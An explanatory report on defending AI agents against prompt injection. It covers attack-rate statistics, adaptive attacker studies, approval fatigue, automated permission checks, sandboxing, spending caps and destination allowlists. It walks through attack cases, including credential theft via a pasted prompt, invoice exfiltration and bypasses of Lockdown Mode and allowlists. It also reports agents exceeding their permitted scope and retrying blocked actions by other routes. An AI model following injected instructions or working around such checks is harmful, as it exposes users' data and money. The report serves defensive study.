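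Zero successes do not imply a success rate of zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. For 720 attempts:

(1 − *p*)^720 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.4%

With a rate above 0.4%, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. (Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer.)

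However, the attempts were not independent, because each scenario ran ten times. A model that resists an attack once will often resist it again, so the repeats may add little information. If we count only the 72 scenarios, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 4%. The right bound lies somewhere between this and the one for all attempts, but we can't tell where without knowing how much outcomes vary between runs of the same scenario. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and if we count each scenario once, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%.

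Both bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. The 72 scenarios came from one company's attackers, so they can't show how often attackers who work differently would succeed. A larger sample from the same source wouldn't change that. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

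Within weeks of auto mode becoming the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger broke it in most of his trials. In a note added to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), Willison accepted a reader's point that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never mistakenly followed malicious instructions from a website. The break is therefore consistent with the Trajectory Labs test result, but it shows that an agent can resist every injected instruction in a test and still run an attacker's code, which would do the user the same damage as a successful injection.

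### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An attacker who fails can try again. For independent attempts, the formula from the first section, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, turns small rates into large ones quickly:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 4% | 34% | 98% | over 99.9% |

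An attacker with a hundred independent tries would succeed at least once about a third of the time if the success rate per try were 0.4%, the lower of the two upper bounds for the Trajectory Labs test, and almost always if it were 4%, the higher bound.

Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than those in the table. For Opus 4.5, a single-attempt rate of 4.7% implies 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because some targets are easier to attack than others. The easier ones are compromised early, so later attempts are made against targets where the chance of success was always well below 4.7%. Putting an average rate into the formula therefore overstates what a persistent attacker can do to one particular target, as long as the attacker doesn't learn from failed attempts.

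Attackers learn from earlier attempts, and the November study from Google DeepMind measured how well attacks work when attackers are good at this. Kurakin and colleagues built 100 scenarios in which an agent works on an ordinary task while an attacker tries to trigger an unrelated tool call. In one, the agent books a tutoring session while the attacker tries to make it enter blood pressure readings in a health tracker. The attackers were sixteen AI agents in eight teams. They shared notes, could look up the best attempts so far, and had at most 320 tries per scenario between them.

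The most resistant model in the study was Google's own Gemini 4 Argon. When the attacking agents also ran on Argon, they hijacked it in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and in 34% within the full budget of 320. If every try had the same chance of success, the rate would have risen from 13% to only about 26%. The 34% result suggests that the attackers improved as they went, although with only 100 scenarios, part of the gap could be luck.

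The attack success rate depended heavily on the attacking model. Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, with 150 tries, never succeeded against Argon. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, succeeded in about 3% of scenarios. As targets, those two models and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted the strongest attacker in only 1% of scenarios.

An attack that works on one person's agent can also help attackers hijack the next person's. When Argon attacked the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash with a fixed set of strategies, the target resisted in 34% of scenarios. When the attackers started with no strategies but could add each successful one to a shared collection, it resisted in 5%.

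The study overstates the danger to users in one respect, because its attacks had harmless goals, and a model that would refuse to steal a password had no such reason to refuse them. Kurakin and colleagues chose these goals to test resistance to injection separately from knowledge of what is harmful, and they note that an attacker could chain harmless-looking steps into a harmful result. They also switched off the defences that Google places around its models. In a smaller experiment with those defences on, GLM-5.3 attacked the older Gemini 3.6 Flash and succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. The only openly available adaptive attack that the researchers could reproduce succeeded in 2.

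An outside tester who finds no successful attacks may simply have a weak attacker, since most researchers do not release their best attack programs for fear of misuse. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that attacking models trained with two published methods found no successful attacks on leading models, while OpenAI's internal GPT-Red reportedly did.

### Is 99% a failing grade?

Willison has long argued that in security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the other 1%. *The Economist* has instead proposed that AI developers accept that their systems will sometimes fail and build in tolerances, as engineers do. The two positions rest on different assumptions about how failures happen.

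A bridge engineer can measure how much steel varies in strength and traffic varies in weight, then add a safety margin. The margin works because nobody is choosing loads to target the weakest girder. A developer can plan in the same way for mistakes an agent makes when no attacker is causing them.

Some attacks also behave almost like random failures. If a criminal sends the same message to a million mailboxes without tailoring it to anyone, each user's risk is roughly the share of agents that obey it. Reducing that share from 1% to 0.1% means 90% fewer victims, and the criminal may then earn too little to continue.

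A targeted attack is different because the attacker can rehearse. Anyone can subscribe to Dots for $20 a month, connect an empty mailbox and send it attack emails all day. The attacker loses some time and perhaps an account to failed attempts, but the victim receives only the email that worked. The victim's risk therefore depends on the best attack the attacker found, not the average one, so a developer who measured 99% resistance against a broad range of attacks has not measured this risk.

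An attack that works in rehearsal may fail against a victim, because the attacker's copy of the agent lacks their memory, contacts and settings, and because a model's output varies from run to run. Kurakin and colleagues counted a scenario as lost after a single success, so their 34% doesn't measure how often the successful texts would work on a real user. David C recommends that developers log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the early failures can reveal it. A provider that watches for failed rehearsals can close the attacker's account or retrain the model before the finished attack reaches anyone.

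Willison's standard is the better one when someone has a reason to target a particular user and the loss would be permanent. In those cases, a safety margin based on the attack success rate is unreliable because it shrinks whenever a stronger attacker appears. Argon went from never failing to failing in 13% of scenarios when Google changed only the attacking model. The engineers' approach holds up better when the margin applies to the damage, because a spending limit stays the same whoever is attacking. But Willison's standard understates how much training has helped most people. The owner of an ordinary mailbox mainly faces bulk attacks and benefits from every fall in the success rate. A journalist with confidential sources, or an employee who can approve a company's payments, benefits much less.

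## Approval of each action, by the user or by an automated check

Even a well-trained model may sometimes output a harmful tool call. The harness can block the call if it is recognised as harmful before it runs. In most agents, users have done this checking through approval prompts, which ask them to allow or refuse a single action. During 2026, developers began giving the task to a second model.

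### Why agents ask for permission

When the model outputs a tool call that needs permission, the harness pauses the loop and shows the call to the user. It carries out the call only if the user agrees. Ordinary software controls this step, so no text in an email can make the harness skip it.

Approval prompts work with any tool, and developers don't have to predict what an attack will look like. They also put the decision to the person who knows what the agent was supposed to do. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in the early summer of 2026 and found that four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. Meta's Rule of Two accepts human approval as a safeguard for an agent with all three properties.

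### Approval fatigue

People who answer many prompts tend to stop reading them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. The best data come from Claude Code, which used to ask for approval before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, an attentive user would also approve 97%. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. But plans are only loosely comparable to commands, because people may reject a plan when they would just prefer a different design.

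Users' settings are stronger evidence, because many people have removed the prompts altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% who allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is nearly equivalent to allowing any command, since a Python script can delete files or send them to a stranger. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off.

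*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People usually overstate how careful they are, so the true figures may be worse.

Reading an approval prompt may not help much either, because many prompts show a command without its effects. A request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not its code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had chosen to approve everything automatically, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative.

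### How auto mode works

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans on 14 August. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, which many people use for work other than programming. The coding tool Cursor introduced a similar check. Gomes and McPeak gave the same reason for it in *Auto-review*: people stop reading repeated prompts.

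In auto mode, the harness first applies the user's rules. It refuses actions that match a "deny" rule, prompts the user about those that match an "ask" rule, and runs most of those that match an "allow" rule. It ignores "allow" rules broad enough to let any code run. It then permits most actions that only read information, and most edits to files in the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to a separate language model, by default Claude Sonnet 5, which decides whether the action may run.

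This checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that these are withheld because an agent could argue persuasively for a bad action, and a web page could contain instructions aimed at the checker. Suppose an instruction hidden in a web page makes the agent send a file of passwords to an unknown address. The checker doesn't receive the page, but it can compare the transfer with the user's request and find that they don't match.

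The check has two stages. A quick first pass answers only yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a slower second pass reasons through the case and can reverse the decision. In Anthropic's tests at launch, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, nearly all of them presumably harmless, and adding the second pass reduced this to 0.4%. But the second pass also let more real dangers through. Among 52 real cases Anthropic had collected of agents overstepping their instructions, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

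Anthropic designed the check never to approve some actions, such as sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The check also blocks many other actions unless the user has asked for them specifically, naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, these include mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems, and the permanent destruction of files that existed before the session.

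Even a rule that the agent must never send data out depends on a model recognising that a command does so. A user can also state a limit in conversation, such as not publishing anything, but the check loses that limit if the harness shortens the transcript and drops the message. Anthropic tells users who want a hard guarantee to write a "deny" rule, which ordinary software enforces.

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for another way to do the task. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked this, and the user could then decide what to do. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary approval prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action.

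### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare auto mode with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

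The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
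| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If an action needed the approval of both the tester and the check, the two together would have stopped

937 + 6 = 943 commands, or 943 / 1,053 ≈ 89.6%

and 110 would have got through. Adding the check to a human reviewer raises the catch rate by 76 percentage points, while adding a human reviewer to the check raises it by about 0.6.

People were also worse at catching the commands that auto mode missed, which is where their help was most needed. They refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5.2%) that it allowed. If their success had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

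Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain only part of that drop. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. Fatigue also can't explain why testers approved about five in six dangerous commands near the start of a session.

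### Would people with something to lose do better?

The 13.6% figure is probably too low for careful users with something at stake. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment where nothing they cared about could break, and they were being paid to complete a study, which may have encouraged them to keep going. A developer whose own database is at risk has a much better reason to read the approval prompt.

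Other experiments have found higher catch rates. Yan (2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*) asked people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of those seven. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*) gave volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, they stopped 45% of the unsafe requests.

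The participants in these studies had nothing to lose either, so stakes can't explain the difference. It probably arose because reviewing was their whole task and bad requests were common. Anthropic's testers had other work to do and met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to how people use an agent. An email assistant's request to buy a lounge pass is also easier to understand than a shell command, so users of personal agents may do better than programmers.

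The survey by Salerno and colleagues covers people with their own work at stake, and 76.6% of them said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests. If that is accurate, they would catch more than the testers did, at least for requests that look dangerous. No experiment cited here measured how much more they would catch.

### Harm in real sessions

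Anthropic also compared the two methods in real use, where users did have something to lose. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 was equivalent to deleting rows from a company's live database.

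6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Auto mode had a lower rate at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

These percentages describe only flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary one. Without the real flagging rates, they also can't show which mode was safer overall. If, hypothetically, the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, serious harm would have turned up in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions (1% × 6.3%) and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions (3% × 2.4%), which would reverse the comparison.

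Users had also chosen their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The grading model could have misjudged what a user had asked for. Many people in manual mode had blanket "allow" rules, so their sessions show how people use manual approval in practice, which may be very different from reading every prompt. Anthropic wrote at launch that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

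### Where automated checks fail

Attackers can also target the check itself. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Apollo shared the attacks that had worked, Anthropic improved the check, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the improved check on attacks that Anthropic had not had access to. It caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, shared and unshared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

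So the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks that Anthropic had studied. But Apollo ran the same attacks against the old and new versions, so none of them had been designed to beat the new one. Adaptive attacks can be far more successful, as they were against the twelve published defences. Auto mode has resisted prompt injection well in tests, but Rehberger broke it.

Independent tests have been much less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, published in April 2026, introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 routine system-maintenance requests that leave the permitted scope unclear. The agent made 253 changes, and 81% of those that exceeded the permitted scope were not blocked. More than a third of the changes were edits to project files, which never reach the check. Even among the actions it reviewed, the check missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

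In a November study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer software. Claude Code's check missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, the check in Codex missed 78 of 84, and the check in Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 28 of 35. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

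The cause was mostly missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read, so a careful human assistant could not have known them without asking. In one task, for example, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but this limit isn't in the request.

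When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the permitted scope, the checks' miss rates for the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The checks also blocked fewer legitimate actions. In 384 new runs with that sentence in the request, no agent attempted an out-of-scope action. The requests came from honest users, though, so the study doesn't show that a clear instruction protects against an attacker.

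Harm hidden inside a program is harder to catch. A command to clear out old build files might delete only those files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a script that the command calls. The command's text is identical in both. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroys a protected file. With auto mode, 62.7% of them ended in harm. (The researchers used one of OpenAI's models as the checker, so the figure doesn't measure Anthropic's own.)

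They then replaced the check with one that first runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace, with no internet connection, and assesses what changed. Harm fell to 6.9%. This suits shell commands because the harness can undo their effects on files. It is less useful for the email assistant because the harness cannot take back a message once it is sent.

### Which approvals are worth keeping

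The evidence favours letting software review routine actions and asking the user only about the few that would be hard or impossible to reverse. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes such a system, built by an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions, and a person reviewed anything sensitive.

People seem to give more thought to serious requests. When Yan's participants approved each action separately, 88% let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport, but only 35% let it read private messages and 21% let it post publicly about their trip. But asking less often may not be enough by itself. In another group, a model handled the safest actions, so participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18, yet they blocked slightly less overreach (53.9% versus 59.6%). The session lasted only minutes,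 so it could not show what happens after weeks of prompts.

The prompt's content also affects how often people approve unsafe actions. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename is ordinary, so a conventional prompt gives the user no reason to refuse. In their experiment, people approved 55% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, but 24% when the prompt quoted the user's original restriction and explained what the action would do, using a record that the agent could not alter. People took a median of 33 seconds to answer the longer prompt instead of 16, which is practical a few times a day but not for every action.

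Approval prompts would be worth keeping before the email assistant first writes to an unfamiliar address, makes a payment above a small sum or permanently deletes anything. It could read, draft and archive without asking, since the user can discard a wrong draft or restore a misplaced message.

Some actions are better ruled out in advance. Yan let a third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. The day's tasks did not require access to private information, so the agent could have completed them under a "never" rule, but 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". When the agent later asked to read their private messages, 17 of the 23 agreed.

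## Isolation and limits on outbound communication

Approval prompts and automated checks work only if a person or a model judges each action correctly. A deterministic limit does not depend on that judgement, because ordinary software applies a fixed rule that no text in the model's input can change. For example, a bank can decline every payment above $50 from the email assistant's card, whether the user or an attacker ordered it.

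*How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic in which a researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Training the model to distrust fetched text couldn't have helped, because the employee had entered the instruction personally. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on the agent's environment could have stopped the theft, either by blocking the outgoing connection or by keeping the credentials where the agent couldn't read them.

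### A separate machine or sandbox

A program normally has the same access to a computer as the person who started it. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), points out that OpenClaw without its sandbox can open any file its user can open, including the credentials OpenClaw stores for its own use. An agent running on a spare computer or in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) can't reach the user's other files.

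Containers are a lighter kind of sandbox. They share the core of the operating system with the host computer, so a flaw in that core may let a program escape. IMDA advises combining containers with other restrictions, such as limits on outgoing connections.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen. The user can make a folder read-only, or let the agent change but not delete the files in it. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine.

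Running the email assistant on a separate machine protects the tax records on the user's laptop and the passwords saved in the laptop's browser. It doesn't protect the mailbox, because the mail is on the provider's server and the assistant has the credentials to reach it.

Some sandboxes last for only one task. VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access* describes software from the internet company Cloudflare that runs OpenClaw in a small virtual machine. When the task ends, the software destroys the machine, along with any malicious program installed on it. But the system also has storage that survives restarts, and if the agent's memory is kept there, any false note an attacker has added to it survives too.

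### Accounts and credentials for the agent alone

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) recommends giving the agent accounts, access tokens (strings that a service accepts in place of a password) and data that exist only for its work. If the email assistant has its own address, banks and shops still send password-reset links to the user's main address, where someone who hijacks the assistant can't read them. The user can also close the assistant's account after an attack without losing their own.

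Many people will still want the assistant in their main mailbox. A read-only token makes the mail server refuse any request to send or delete a message, so a hijacker can't erase the landlord's emails or write to the user's friends. The hijacker can still read everything and may be able to send it out through another tool.

A token can also expire. If it lasts an hour, an attacker who copies it has at most an hour to use it. This does little against quick theft, since a program can copy a lot of mail in a few minutes, but it stops the attacker from returning months later with access the user had forgotten about.

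IMDA advises against giving the agent real credentials. Instead, the agent's requests contain a placeholder, which a proxy (a separate program that handles all the agent's requests) replaces with the real credential. An attacker who hijacks the agent then can't steal the credential and use it elsewhere, but can still misuse the account through the agent for as long as the hijacking lasts.

A user can restrict an agent's access only as finely as each service allows. If a mail provider offers only full access, the user cannot limit the agent to reading mail.

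### Spending caps

A spending cap limits direct financial loss, but how much depends on its terms. A limit of $50 per purchase still lets an attacker take $500 in ten purchases, and a limit of $50 a month lets an attacker who goes unnoticed take $600 in a year. A prepaid card with $50 on it and no automatic top-up limits the total loss to $50. The bank or card company has to enforce the cap, because an attacker may get the model to ignore a limit written in its instructions.

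Willison similarly advised in 2025 that any credentials a coding agent can see should belong to test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief can't run up a large bill.

A card limit doesn't prevent every financial loss. The assistant might accept a quote by email and leave the user with an invoice to dispute. It can also run up charges with the company that supplies the model, so the user's account there needs its own cap. Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched* cites a journalist who used 180 million tokens while experimenting with OpenClaw, even though he was not under attack.

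### Lists of permitted destinations

Limits on outbound communication are meant to prevent data theft. The usual method is an allowlist, a list of approved destinations. A proxy or firewall blocks requests to any other destination. IMDA prefers a proxy, which can also inspect the contents of the agent's requests, limit their number and log them.

The email assistant needs to reach its mail provider, the payment company and the supplier of the model. Even if it can connect only to those three, it can still email an attacker, because the mail provider will deliver a message to any address. The user therefore also needs a list of permitted recipients, which the mail system or the harness checks before sending a message. If the list contains only the plumber and the accountant, the check blocks a message to the attacker's address, however cleverly the attacker worded the instruction. It doesn't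 block a message to the plumber, even if the attacker has taken over the plumber's account.

Restricting a browsing tool to a short list of sites would make it almost useless, so Anthropic uses a different rule for the web-fetch tool in its Claude chat app. As Willison (2026) explains, the tool may open only addresses that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned. The software therefore refuses any address that the model has composed to carry stolen data.

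### Backups that the agent cannot reach

Backups limit the damage from deletion and corruption, but not from theft. If a separate service copies the user's mail every night, an attacker who empties the mailbox destroys at most a day's messages. The assistant's credentials must not work on that service, or the attacker can delete the copies too. A phone that synchronises with the mailbox is no substitute, because it will usually delete the same messages.

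IMDA applies the same principle to the rules on outgoing connections, the activity logs and the switch that stops the agent. A separate system should control all three, because an agent that can turn off its own restrictions "is not contained".

The agent's memory also needs a backup. Microsoft says that a copy of OpenClaw's workspace folder preserves the agent's working state without its credentials, while a copy of the whole OpenClaw folder includes them and is more dangerous to lose. If an attacker planted a false memory before the user made the copy, restoring the copy also restores the false memory. Keeping several dated copies gives the user a chance of finding one without it.

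### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Most people will never set up a proxy, but they can get some of the same protection by turning on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT's settings. OpenAI introduced it for large organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts on 4 June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026).

The mode turns off agent mode and deep research, in which ChatGPT works through many sources to write a report. ChatGPT can't download files for analysis and may not show images in ordinary answers. Users can't give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace. On personal accounts, the mode also blocks any live access to outside services, or changes made through connected apps, that conflict with its protections. Shopping agents and the personal finance feature are unavailable.

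Web browsing still works, but only with copies of pages that OpenAI has stored. If a hijacked model puts private data in a web address, the data therefore never reaches the attacker's server.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode blocks only the last step of a data theft, sending the data out. OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that injected instructions could still reach the model through a stored web page or an uploaded file and make ChatGPT's answer wrong.

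The mode also leaves several routes open. It doesn't restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In workplaces that manage their own accounts, it doesn't automatically disable every connected app. Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow, and OpenAI advises against allowing any action whose effects an outsider might be able to see. On personal accounts, the user can turn the mode off for a single chat, which creates an opening for anyone who can persuade them to do so. OpenAI says the mode substantially reduces the risk of data theft but isn't guaranteed to prevent it.

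At launch, OpenAI said the mode was for a small group of security-conscious users, such as executives or security teams at prominent organisations, and was "not necessary for most users". OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the loss of function is worthwhile for people whose identity, work or data puts them at elevated risk (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison welcomed the mode because no AI system decides whether to apply the restrictions. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined data thief.

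His inference seems right, and it applies to far more people than the intended users OpenAI describes. Many ordinary users have medical letters or bank statements in their chats. An attacker is less likely to single them out than an executive, but they would lose just as much privacy in a bulk attack.

Lockdown Mode would remove most of the email assistant's functions. The assistant could still summarise documents the user uploaded, draft replies and look for a plumber in stored web pages, which may be out of date. It couldn't send the replies or pay the plumber. OpenAI's list of restrictions doesn't mention Dots by name, but a Dot under the same restrictions could do little.

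### Gaps in the rules

Deterministic limits also fail, usually because the rule allows more than its designers realised or because another part of the product offers a way around it. Three cases from 2026 involved well-known products:

- Claude Cowork's list of permitted destinations included an Anthropic service through which files could reach an attacker's account, and Anthropic now accepts only requests tied to the user's own session.
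- Claude's web-fetch rule allowed a kind of link that a hostile site could use to learn a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.
- A page-preview feature in ChatGPT offered a way around Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI closed on 18 September, as reported in The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

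Anthropic learned from the Cowork case that putting a destination on the allowed list gives an agent every function available there. Its engineers had thought of the list as a set of safe places. Lists can also contain outright mistakes. Willison describes a 2025 case in which Salesforce's business software still trusted an expired web domain, so researchers could register it. In another case he describes, the default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a site where anyone can record incoming requests.

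Each of these gaps has a definite cause in the software or its settings, unlike a model's susceptibility to injection. Engineers can find the cause, change it and repeat the attack. If the software now blocks the request, it will block the same request every time, however the attacker words the instruction to the model. Retraining a model gives no such certainty. If attacks succeeded 2% of the time before retraining, testers would need to see about 150 independent attacks fail in a row to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, and a new wording might still succeed.

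But other gaps may remain after one is closed. The Hacker News reports that another company, Parameter Labs, had described a separate flaw in the same ChatGPT preview feature a week before the Lockdown Mode flaw became public. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had revealed an unintended route to the internet from the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. Every attacker who knows about such a gap can use it repeatedly until someone closes it. The security company PromptArmor, which reported the Cowork flaw in January, says in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the underlying weakness was known but unrepaired when Cowork launched.

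The March flaw also shows that a limit can weaken the model's own resistance. Check Point, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), explains that the model operated on the assumption that the sandbox couldn't send data out, so it didn't treat the leak as an outside transfer that it should resist or refer to the user. If hijacking succeeds 1% of the time and the sandbox has a 1% chance of containing a usable gap, multiplying the two gives a combined risk of one in 10,000. That figure is too low if models resist less when they appear to be safely confined.

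Anthropic found that widely used components, such as the software that runs virtual machines, held up well, while the parts it had built around them failed. This is a reason to prefer products that rely on old, heavily tested tools for their most important limits.

How quickly a flaw is fixed depends on who runs the software. OpenAI fixed the Lockdown Mode flaw on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. People who run OpenClaw have to install its updates themselves. IMDA reports that by late April 2026 a public database listed more than 400 OpenClaw vulnerabilities, including over 100 rated high in severity and more than 10 rated critical.

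### Advice for people who run OpenClaw

IMDA and Microsoft both recommend running the agent on an isolated machine, with accounts created only for the agent, no sensitive data and restricted outgoing connections. Microsoft reasons that OpenClaw users should expect the agent to process malicious text eventually, so they should plan for containment and recovery as well as prevention. It advises them to treat the machine as disposable, check the agent's saved instructions for rules they didn't write, reinstall the system regularly and rebuild it at once if the agent behaves oddly.

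IMDA, writing in May, focuses more on configuration. OpenClaw's default settings are permissive, and in a shared chat channel it may follow instructions from anyone who can post, so the user should restrict who can. OpenClaw also saves its logs by default to a temporary folder that the computer clears on restart, so a user who wants to investigate an attack needs to store them elsewhere.

IMDA's most useful suggestion may be to test the limits by trying to break them. The user asks the agent to open a file it shouldn't be able to read, or to use an application it has no access to, and checks that the attempt fails. Another setting on the machine may stop a restriction in a settings file from working, and this test reveals the problem in minutes. The email assistant's owner could ask it to email an address outside the permitted list and to make a payment above the card's limit.

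Much of this advice assumes a company with security staff, and Microsoft's instructions rely mainly on its own business products. Kaspersky's version, which is more practical at home, uses a spare computer or rented server, throwaway accounts for messaging apps, and a network connection isolated from the household's other devices. Kaspersky also notes that OpenClaw still sends everything it processes to the model's provider. Isolation can't prevent this, because the agent has to send data to the model to work.

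### How much usefulness survives

Ross McKerchar, Sophos's head of security, writes in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* that OpenClaw can run "safely" (his quotation marks) only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data. He thinks even organisations with deep AI and security experience will struggle to reduce the risk effectively while "still retaining any productivity value". IMDA agrees that users must trade some helpfulness for safety, but still considers limited use worthwhile.

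McKerchar offers no measurements, and his doubt is much more convincing for some tasks than for others. A coding agent can do most of its work on a copy of a project and rarely needs to write to strangers. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that blocked network access by default and allowed changes only inside the project folder, permission prompts fell by 84%. The agent became less tiresome to use because it no longer had to ask before each step inside the sandbox, but the figure doesn't show how many tasks failed because the sandbox blocked a connection the agent needed.

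Anthropic's experience with Cowork shows some drawbacks of isolation. At first, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and if the machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable. Anthropic moved the main loop outside and kept only code execution inside, which it says made little difference to security. It also moved locally installed connectors outside, partly because some had to work with other programs on the user's computer. Isolation also meant that companies' security software could no longer monitor what the agent was doing.

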